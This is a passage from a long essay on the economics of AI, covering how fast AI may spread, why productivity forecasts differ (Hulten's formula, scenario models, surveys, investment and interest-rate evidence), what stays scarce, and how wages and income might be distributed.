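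This obstacle may be easier to remove than a licensing law. Khan Academy has redesigned its service so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, and Oreopoulos and Low's data mostly predate that change. A teacher could also include a conversation with the tutor in the lesson. But either approach requires schools to change how students work, much as factory owners had to do more than install a motor.

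### Decades or years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no particular level of ability will cause a sudden jump in output. Developers still have to turn general models into useful products, workers have to learn to use them, firms have to reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules. The pace of these changes depends on how quickly people and institutions adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes could do serious harm.

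Their more recent position leaves more room for rapid change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they expect AI to keep improving quickly and treat today's obstacles as ones that people can reform. For example, clinical trials delay new drugs, so they ask how regulators could speed up testing. They also criticise people who resist self-driving cars despite the cars' better safety record. If such reforms succeed, past rates of diffusion will be a less reliable guide to how fast AI spreads.

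AI may spread faster than electricity did, partly because the firms that use it need little new equipment. A factory owner in 1900 might have had to wait for a power line and then build a new factory to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas an accounting firm can start using a new AI model on the day it is released. Roodman and Bye also found that AI is getting cheaper much faster than electricity did. Fiszbein and colleagues' results suggest that a low price can make a large difference, though even the factories near hydroelectric plants needed years to reorganise.

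AI can also do some of the work of installing itself. Agents can connect a model to old software, turn scattered documents into usable records and write training materials. In the J-curve example, if AI did half the work of those ten employees, output would fall to 95 instead of 90 during the transition. Managers would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade employees to accept new jobs. Both tasks may take longest in the organisations that would gain most from changing.

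New firms can avoid much of this difficulty because they have no old procedures to replace. If AI-based firms began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have more than half of it within six years. If their share doubled every two years, it would take almost 12. Established firms would also have to adapt faster or lose customers. This seriously challenges any forecast based on how slowly existing companies change.

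Competition of this kind should work well in software, marketing and bookkeeping. It will be much weaker in public schools, which don't usually close when a better school opens, and in hospitals, which need buildings, licences and trained staff. A new construction company can use AI from its first day but still has to find electricians.

However, even cautious industries sometimes adopt technology quickly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to protect against the risks. This suggests that firms will not always wait until AI is safe. Rapid adoption also creates a risk of accidents, which could lead governments to restrict AI and slow its later spread.

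Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread therefore seems plausible for hospitals, schools and building sites, but too slow for much office work. Suppose AI raises output by 50% in every industry, and that half the economy takes five years to adopt it fully while the other half takes 30. If each half keeps its share of the economy, AI would add nearly five percentage points a year to growth for the first five years, and less than one point a year for the next 25. Growth could stay higher only if AI kept improving enough to raise the fast half's output further, or if the slow half adopted it sooner.

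## Why forecasts of AI-driven growth differ so widely

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68 points. Both estimates use the same formula, and they differ tenfold only because the economists put different numbers into it. Forecasts of double-digit growth also depend on factors the formula leaves out, such as research done by AI and a rapid build-up of machines.

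### One formula, two answers

The formula applies a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If bookkeeping makes up 4% of a bakery's costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.4%, so the bakery can produce about 0.4% more with the same resources. Hulten's theorem extends this to a whole economy, where a small improvement in one kind of work raises TFP by the percentage saving multiplied by that work's share of GDP.

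Nothing else matters if firms already divide their resources well. The last dollar they spend on each kind of work is then worth about the same, so even if the bakery responds by shifting a few dollars from other work to bookkeeping, it gains almost nothing.

For AI, the formula becomes

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

The labour share is there because AI saves labour but not the buildings and equipment that a task also uses. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side. Acemoglu's are

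0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, slightly less than the 0.71% in his April 2024 draft. The table starts from his figures and switches to Aghion and Bunel's one at a time.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
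| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

In proportional terms, the number of tasks AI can affect explains nearly half of the gap, the share of those tasks worth automating explains another third, and the labour share explains very little.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains why Acemoglu's first two inputs are so low. He distinguishes easy tasks, which AI learns quickly because success is clear, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He argues that AI can only imitate average human performance on hard tasks, and that workers who lose easy tasks move into hard ones, where AI helps little. AI improves fastest at work a computer can check, but it has also improved a great deal at other work since 2024, so his inputs are probably too low.

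*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much improvements in AI models could change a growth forecast. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. If that progress continued for five years, AI would reduce the time per task by about 64%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. The paper also assumes that AI is always cheap enough to be worth using, and estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, or 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

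### Large savings and new products

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 90%, and those tasks make up 10% of spending, the theorem gives a gain of 9%. If workers and machines can move freely between tasks, the exact gain is 15% when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. It is 90% when σ is 2, because firms then shift production towards the cheaper tasks until those tasks account for more than half of all spending.

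The formula also gives no weight to anything that doesn't exist yet. A drug nobody has invented has no share of GDP, so its share times any saving is zero. Someone who used the formula in 1890 would have valued the electric motor by what it saved on steam power and missed the refrigerator. Several cautious estimates have this gap. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* acknowledges that its calculation keeps the list of tasks fixed and leaves out any speedup in research.

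Finally, the formula gives only the rise in TFP. GDP usually rises by more, because firms buy more machines when machines become more useful, and the extra machines also add to output.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model that includes this extra investment. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. The institute is part of the AI developer Anthropic, so it has a commercial interest in what people expect from AI. The economists say their three scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

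In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of US workers. Tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. All results are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
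| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Hulten's formula gives nearly the same TFP gains. For the substantial scenario, it is

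0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

where 0.6 is the labour share and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, the productivity gain. The exact figure for this channel is 2.9%, because the work that AI doesn't improve holds output back a little.

Most of the extra GDP comes from extra capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The model's normal capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, so the addition is worth nearly two years of GDP. Companies would have to build almost all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, investing more than half of GDP every year on top of normal investment. Even the substantial scenario requires extra investment of about 14% of GDP a year.

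These amounts are hard to believe. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than historical saving rates would allow, but argue that investors around the world pay for computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two. When they make the supply of capital one third as responsive, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%.

Two omissions, by contrast, lower the model's growth estimates. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also includes only a weak feedback effect from research. Higher output pays for more research, but new ideas don't automate any further tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of this effect "likely a lower bound". The speed at which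 AI itself improves is one of the model's inputs, so a scenario can still include AI that speeds up AI research. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and any fall in demand caused by unemployed people spending less.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to see what the public expects. By 2030, 52% expect AI to be able to run a small online business without employees, and 39% expect it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery, while 40% think it never will. They didn't ask about GDP, so they put each person's answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

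Responses vary widely around that median. About 30% of respondents expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expect it to cut the time by at least half. The middle half of the results ranges from a 3% to a 19% gain in GDP. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions required for the model, and those who answered "not sure" may well have different expectations.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

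Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They doubt this will happen in the next 10 to 15 years because they think five conditions would all have to hold.

The first condition for rapid growth is that automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth only after long and variable delays. They suspect that many people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings. A programmer whose job has changed completely in two years may expect hospitals and building firms to change as quickly.

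Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, which the Baumol effect makes less likely. If half of spending goes to automated goods whose output grows by 30% a year, and the other half goes to things whose output grows by 2%, GDP grows by 16%. If the automated goods become so cheap that they make up only a fifth of spending, GDP growth drops to 7.6%, even though output of those goods still grows by 30%. Moll and Imas list several things that could take up the rest of the spending, including messy jobs, services people value for the human contact, and scarce physical inputs.

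The third condition is that somebody buys the extra output and firms invest to produce it. If income moves from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to shareholders, who save more, firms may not expect enough sales to justify new factories. Governments and central banks can support spending, so weak demand seems more likely to delay rapid growth than to prevent it.

Fourth, AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the value it creates. A country that loses its payment system for a month could lose a year's worth of ordinary growth.

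The last condition, explosive technological progress from automated research, is the least certain of the five because the evidence on whether such research would accelerate or fade is very weak.

Moll and Imas are right that each condition could fail, but double-digit growth doesn't strictly require all five. The extreme Anthropic scenario reaches 15% growth with AI doing 30% of the economy's work and very little extra growth from research, though it assumes that AI keeps improving quickly. Epoch AI's GATE model also gives double-digit growth well before full automation. Their argument works better against growth that stays above 10% for a decade or more than against a burst of a year or two while firms adopt AI, which requires much less.

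Moll has also bet against very fast growth, together with Andrew Ho. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, and Tom Cohen took the other side. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level reached at least a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Changes to the statistics that treat AI systems as part of the population don't count either.

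MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen stand to lose $60,000 or win $240,000. They break even if the chance of 15% growth is 20%, so the bet shows only that they put the chance above 20% and their opponents put it below. People who expect fast growth may also have wanted better odds than their forecasts alone would justify, because they would win only if they had become much richer and the money mattered less to them, though MacAskill would give his winnings to charity. Moll could also win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth if the US economy grew by 12% every year, because that is below the bet's 15% threshold.

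### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists and 38 superforecasters to consider slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

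| Median growth forecast, if AI progress is rapid | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The first column is not very informative, because the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030 and the forecast covers the five years before that. The second column is much more informative, because it shows that economists expect growth of only 3.5% when machines have been able to do most work as cheaply as people for over 15 years.

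Forecasters who expected less growth mainly cited slow diffusion. Many pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. Karger and colleagues report that people with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

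The economists' figure seems too low for the world the scenario describes. Electrification was slow, but it eventually gave American manufacturing a decade of TFP growth above 5% a year, even though electric motors could not do a paralegal's job or build more motors. If robots cost no more than workers, firms would have strong reasons to build them in enormous numbers. The economists' figure would require something to stop them for two decades. The economists were far from certain, and the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7%.

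The sample may not represent the profession well. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The survey also closed in February 2026, so respondents hadn't seen the year's later advances.

### What investment and interest rates imply

Investment decisions also give some evidence of what investors expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together these companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and they are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. That would be 3.4% of US GDP, a very large share for five companies but far less than the extreme Anthropic scenario would require.

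One model starts from companies' planned spending on AI and assumes they would invest that much only if they expected matching profits. In the model, the best amount of capital for a company rises in proportion to its productivity, so a sudden jump in productivity leaves it with too little capital, and investment surges while it catches up. The planned spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold.

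Such a jump has a limited effect on the whole economy because the AI sector is still small. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario for 2030, the sector grows from about 3% of the economy to 8%. This raises total output by about 5%, or slightly more than one percentage point of extra growth a year.

Their higher scenarios assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both happen, AI-sector productivity ends up about 20 times its original level. The extra growth by 2030 in this top scenario is up to 58 percentage points in the abstract but about 40 in the introduction. Both figures depend on the assumed 50% chance as well as on investment data. The economists chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

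Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* therefore recommends the 5-point scenario as the most useful for decisions, but notes that even this scenario needs strong assumptions about market power and the cost of expanding quickly. AI spending is good evidence of what a few companies expect, but those companies can be wrong, so it is weaker evidence of what will happen. Telecommunications firms, for example, invested about 1.5% of GDP a year at the peak of the late-1990s boom, and many lost a great deal of money.

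Interest rates reflect the expectations of many more people. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. If most people think this way, lenders can charge more, so interest rates rise. Economists often write the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) as

r = ρ + θg

where g is expected growth, ρ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) set ρ to 1% and θ to 1. A rise in growth from 2% to 30% would then raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. They add that fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save.

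No rich country has real interest rates near 31%, so investors as a group are not certain that explosive growth is about to begin. But the calculation assumes that everyone knows the growth rate in advance. If investors saw a 20% chance of 30% growth next year and an 80% chance of 2% growth, the same reasoning would give a one-year rate of nearly 8%.

Uncertainty can make expected growth affect interest rates much less. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point. Cautious investors still want safe assets in case the AI boom never comes, and they accept a low return for that protection. The extra return they demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points. Ordinary interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth,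 but they don't show that investors consider it impossible. Rates might also stay low if most people expected the gains to go to somebody else.

### The inputs that matter most

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wide range of forecasts largely to disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. Cunningham similarly concluded that people disagree about AI rather than about economics, but a survey by Karger and colleagues suggested the opposite.

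Each explanation holds for part of the range of forecasts. Differences among the cautious forecasts come mainly from estimates of how many tasks AI can affect, and then from how many of those tasks are worth automating. Oxford Economics, for example, expects generative AI to make the US economy 3.5% more productive within a decade, and reports other long-run estimates from about 1% to more than 12%. Better AI would increase both numbers of tasks, so differences of this size can come mostly from beliefs about how good AI will be.

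The modest and extreme Anthropic scenarios differ about twentyfold in their GDP gains. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people and firms use it for three times the share of that work, and the gain from each use is 2.7 times as large on a logarithmic scale. These factors multiply to about 20, and each accounts for roughly a third of the difference. Beliefs about adoption therefore matter about as much as beliefs about what AI can do.

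However, no plausible setting of these inputs produces lasting growth of 30%. Suppose firms already used AI for all cognitive work and it kept improving as fast as in the extreme scenario, by about 10% a year. Hulten's formula would then give

0.6 × 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Even that would shrink as people spent more of their money on other work. Anyone who forecasts lasting explosive growth must also believe that machines will soon do most physical work, including building more machines, or that automated research will keep speeding up progress across the economy. Most of the distance between a forecast of 5% and one of 30% comes from these two beliefs.

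GDP figures will do little to resolve the disagreement for a while, because almost all the difference between the Anthropic scenarios comes after 2027. Economists can measure several of the inputs sooner, including how much work people do with AI, how much time it saves them, and how quickly companies can add computers and robots.

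## What stays scarce when machine work is cheap

Some people who expect AI to make the world much richer also expect it to end material scarcity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", according to Fortune (2026). In an essay quoted by PC Gamer, he imagines a world "where we cure all diseases" and have much more time for our families. Elon Musk told the British prime minister in 2023 that AI would bring a "universal high income" and make jobs optional.

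The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla gives a more detailed version in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024). He imagines that in 25 years or more, machines could deliver housing, energy, health care, food and transport almost free. Everyone would enjoy "a standard of living that kings and popes could have only dreamed of". He guesses that somebody earning $40,000 a year could then buy more than somebody earning $400,000 can today.

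Khosla's forecast assumes growth of about 5% a year for 50 years, which is not explosive. That would make Americans 11 times richer, with GDP of roughly $1 million per person. He adds that governments would have to redistribute income, and that steel, cement and copper might remain constraints.

Altman's slogan dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that electricity would become too cheap to meter. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but reactors and power lines did not, and utilities still meter electricity.

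### Keynes's two predictions

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast during the Great Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4–2.1% a year. He thought this could solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, if there were no major wars or large rise in population. People would still want something to do, so they would share the remaining work in a 15-hour week.

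Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we satisfy only by rising above other people. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn to other things.

Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, checked these predictions against British data.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's prediction for 2030 |
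|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (1931 = 1) | 1 | 5.15 | 4 to 8 |
| Men's paid work, hours per year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |

Keynes was right about income, but only because people kept working more than 15 hours a week. Even quadrupling income on a 15-hour week would have required output per hour to rise about 13-fold. By 2011 it had risen about sevenfold, if we divide GDP per person by men's hours. Britain would still have been about 2.2 times as rich as in 1931 if everyone had cut their hours by the same proportion to reach Keynes's level, but hardly anybody chose to do so.

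People did take a lot of extra free time, mostly in old age. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58% more hours of leisure and housework over his lifetime than one in 1931. Expected retirement had grown from under 5 years to over 16. Keynes's 15-hour week, with the life expectancy experts then foresaw, would have increased those hours by 53%. Leisure alone rose by about 42%, less than Keynes would have expected, because men now do more housework. A long retirement also costs money, which gave people a reason to keep working full time when younger.

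Other explanations for the long hours include new products, advertising and the wish to keep up with the neighbours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, arguing that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. The first claim is too strong for Britain, where men's hours fell by another 11% between 1981 and 2011 in Crafts's data. Whichever explanation matters most, people still cared about prices after their incomes had risen fivefold.

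### What more AI can and cannot relax

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists energy, land, minerals, human attention, care and positional goods among what AGI may leave scarce. AI would ease some of these scarcities much more than others.

Energy may become scarcer at first because AI uses so much of it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman discusses why energy is the binding constraint on building chips. A data centre that earns 50 cents from each kilowatt-hour can outbid a family that pays 20 cents to heat its home. Over a longer period, AI should ease this limit considerably by designing better power stations and running the robots that build them. Khosla expects AI to find copper, lithium and cobalt faster than people use them. Physical limits on energy and materials are still distant, so these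 shortages look temporary, although they could last 20 years.

Machines can't produce permission to build. AI could design a block of flats and complete the planning application in an afternoon, but it can't make the neighbours agree, and they could use the same AI to write better objections. A parliament, however, can allow more building at almost no cost by changing the law. If robots made construction nearly free, planning rules would make up a much larger share of the price of a home, and voters might become less willing to tolerate them.

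Even with permission to build, a home needs a location. Suppose a house in a popular city costs $500,000, of which $300,000 is for the land. If robots make the building 90% cheaper, the house costs $320,000, a saving of 36%. Buyers who have become richer may then bid up the price of land until the saving disappears. AI can help by making distance matter less. A long commute is easier if the passenger can sleep in a self-driving car, and Khosla thinks automated transport could let existing streets carry ten times as many people. But the number of homes within a short walk of a particular beach or park would still be limited.

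The best locations are partly what the economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called positional goods. The value of these goods depends on how they compare with what other people have, so growth can't provide them for everyone. If every child gets an excellent AI tutor, all of them may learn more, but the most prestigious university will still have the same number of places. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of any one ranking, though AI can let more people come first at something by creating new things to be good at, such as new games.

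Experiments suggest that people want exclusivity for its own sake. In one that Imas describes in *What will be scarce?*, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone.

Imas is more interested in what he calls relational goods, which people value partly because a person made or provided them. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. In another experiment, people bid for art prints. They valued a human artist's print 44% more when it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for a print made with AI.

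Imas argues that spending will shift towards relational goods as people get richer. The richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, and the ratio is higher for restaurants, entertainment and education. Philip Trammell, who wrote the review of growth models with Korinek, disagrees. In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that the rich already spent more on human performers in the Dark Ages. He estimates that people have become hundreds of times richer since then, but they still spend almost nothing on performers because inventors keep creating other things for them to buy.

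The two economists continued the argument in June 2026 on a podcast hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. Imas said performers were the wrong example, and that a doctor whose paperwork is fully automated may still have a job because patients want to hear a diagnosis from a person. Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist in the distant past who wrongly expected people to tire of horses, yogurt and yurts, and to spend all their money on singers.

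Trammell's objection is a good reason not to predict everyone's future spending from what rich people buy today. Imas can answer that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those people have jobs because machines can't yet do the work, and Imas says economists don't have the data to tell how many customers would pay extra for a person once machines can.

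More AI would let people provide more human services, up to a point, by freeing them from other work. Someone who no longer processes invoices could coach a children's football team. But an hour of one-to-one care always takes an hour of somebody's time. If people provide an average of ten hours of such care a week, they can't receive more than ten hours on average.

Attention has an even firmer limit. Khosla notes that all forms of art will compete for the same 24 hours a day. AI can free some of those hours by doing people's jobs and chores, but it will also produce far more for them to watch, read and listen to. If the number of podcasts rises tenfold and total listening time doubles, the average podcast gets 80% less listening time. Listeners would be better off, but finding an audience would be much harder.

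### A household with free goods and expensive housing

Suppose a household spends its whole income of $60,000 a year, and then manufactured goods and software become free while housing and care do not. The table shows how many times over the household could afford what it bought before, depending on the share of its budget that went to the goods that are now free.

| Share of budget that becomes free | Cost of the old way of life | Times affordable, if housing and care keep their prices | Times affordable, if their prices rise by half |
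|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $48,000 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 40% | $36,000 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 60% | $24,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | $12,000 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 90% | $6,000 | 10 | 6.7 |

If s is the share of the budget that becomes free, the third column is 1/(1 − s). Unless housing gets cheaper, a household that spends a third of its income on it can therefore afford its current mix of purchases at most three times over, however cheap everything else becomes. For Khosla's $40,000 to buy as much as $400,000 does now, 90% of the budget would have to become free, or everything in it would have to become 90% cheaper.

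The last column matters because other households would have money to spare too. If there were no more homes than before, these households would bid up rents. If its remaining costs then rose by half, a household that had saved only 20% would end up poorer, unless it owned its home.

These figures leave out anything the household couldn't have bought before. A cure for a child's cancer might be worth more to a family than everything else it owns, but would add nothing to the third column. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how much easier it becomes to pay the bills, but they can greatly understate the total benefit of new inventions.

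### Who receives the output

The household in the example kept its income of $60,000. Whether a real one would depends on what happens to wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) He concludes that wages would stay above zero, but could not exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker:

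highest wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the same work

If replacing a bookkeeper costs $25,000 a year in computing, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than that. A bookkeeper can still earn $25,000, because hiring one frees that much computing for something else. Firms would automate all work that is essential for growth and might leave people some of the rest, such as hospitality or live performance. Wages in those jobs would be capped in the same way, since firms would automate them too if workers cost more than the computing needed to replace them.

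The cap is fixed in the long run only because Restrepo assumes that AI eventually stops becoming more efficient and that computing stops getting cheaper relative to other goods. If the bookkeeper's work later took $2,500 worth of computing, the cap would fall to $2,500. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently been falling about 13-fold a year, so the cap would depend heavily on when that decline ends. In a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, better technology makes each unit of computing produce more, and the equations imply that wages keep rising.

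Output rises faster than wages in both versions. Labour's share of income can't exceed people's share of the economy's total capacity for work, measured in computing power:

labour share ≤ human capacity / (human capacity + machine capacity)

Once machines could do as much work as everyone on Earth, the limit would be 50%. If computing power then doubled every ten months, as it recently has, the limit would fall to about 1.5% after five years.

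Even so, Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. He imagines some workers withdrawing to a zone without AI and producing as before. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive market they must be able to earn at least as much outside it.

This result offers workers only limited reassurance. It covers the sum of all wages, so some workers can still lose. The workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with data centres for both. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects it to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The comparison is also with an economy that has no computing power, so total wages can still fall on the way to full automation. They can drop suddenly if AI learns to do a job when there is already plenty of computing power to run it, because workers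 who had been scarce lose the extra pay that scarcity brought them.

Restrepo and Imas disagree most about whether enough computing can make up for the absence of a person. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Most surely would not. But people may not accept a machine-made substitute for a ceramic bowl from a friend. If they refuse a substitute at any price, the cap on wages doesn't apply, and wages for such work could rise along with customers' incomes.

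A small share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. With output per person ten times higher, total wages would be unchanged if the labour share fell from today's 60% or so to 6%. They would rise by two thirds if the share fell to 10%, and drop by 75% if it fell to 1.5%.

The rest would go to the owners of machines, computers and land, and ownership is very unequal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything. As wages become less important, the distribution of income will look more like the distribution of shares.

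Governments could change this. Growiec and his colleagues review many proposals and favour ones that spread the returns from capital, either through a universal basic income funded by capital taxes or by giving every citizen a stake in capital. If the economy were ten times larger, a 20% tax on all income, shared equally, would pay everyone twice today's average income, provided the tax didn't reduce output. Taxes on wages would raise very little by then.

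A country can use this remedy only if it can tax the owners. If foreign companies own the AI that does a country's work, much of the income goes abroad. Kalash warns in *The Abundance Paradox* that wealthy states might be able to afford such payments while poorer ones became more dependent on foreign AI providers. He offers no data, but countries that depend on exporting office work or factory goods have reason to worry.

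Redistribution could also be hard early on, before AI has made the economy much larger. Patel asked his guests about a period in which AI replaces many workers without creating enough wealth to compensate them. For example, if AI does a $200,000 job for $190,000, the $10,000 saved is far too little to replace the lost salary. Trammell thinks a long period like this is possible but unlikely, because AI good enough to replace so many people would probably also make output grow very fast.

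### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it can miss large gains from things that become free. Suppose someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return gets the same service free from AI and spends the $300 on restaurant meals. GDP is unchanged, although they now have both the tax return and the meals. If they instead work fewer hours and earn $300 less, GDP falls.

Altman and Khosla both suggest that GDP could fall in an economy where prices keep dropping. GDP in current dollars could, but economists measure growth after adjusting for price changes, so falling prices alone would not make it negative. However, the adjustment weights each product by how much people spend on it, so once they spend hardly anything on a product, making it twice as good or half as expensive adds almost nothing to measured growth. Products that were free from the start often don't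 appear in GDP at all.

GDP can also rise without making people better off. If every family hires a second tutor to compete for the same university places, GDP includes all the tutors' fees, even if the same children get in. Ruan proposes judging economic activity by how much it helps people and communities to flourish, but deliberately gives no formula, so the proposal can't yet replace GDP in a forecast.

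A forecast of 30% GDP growth is different from a forecast that life will improve at that rate. AI could cure several major diseases within a decade, one of the greatest improvements in human history, while GDP grew by only 4% a year.

### Growth and what people need

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks most studies of AI and growth focus too much on what the technology can supply. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that few of them ask what the higher productivity will be for. Growth comes from solving problems that people care about, and a problem stops driving growth once a technology has solved it.

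Coyle illustrates this with a medieval scribe, who took about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing now makes up 0.5% of British GDP, though a scribe might have concluded that it would become the main source of economic growth. Electricity generation makes up about 2%. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second, and people turned to other problems. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, and value to move towards human relationships, trust and handmade things.

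She is probably right that successful AI would end up as a small share of spending, as the Baumol effect also implies. But a technology with a small share today may still have contributed a lot to growth, and quickly, while it spread. Electricity helped American factories achieve a decade of very rapid productivity growth before people came to take it for granted.

Unsolved problems such as ageing, dementia and the cost of housing would also be enough to keep a much more productive economy busy for a long time, and billions of people still lack things that people in richer countries consider basic. Many of them can't pay for what they need, so the demand that Coyle considers essential depends partly on who receives the income from AI.

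### Life at ten times today's income

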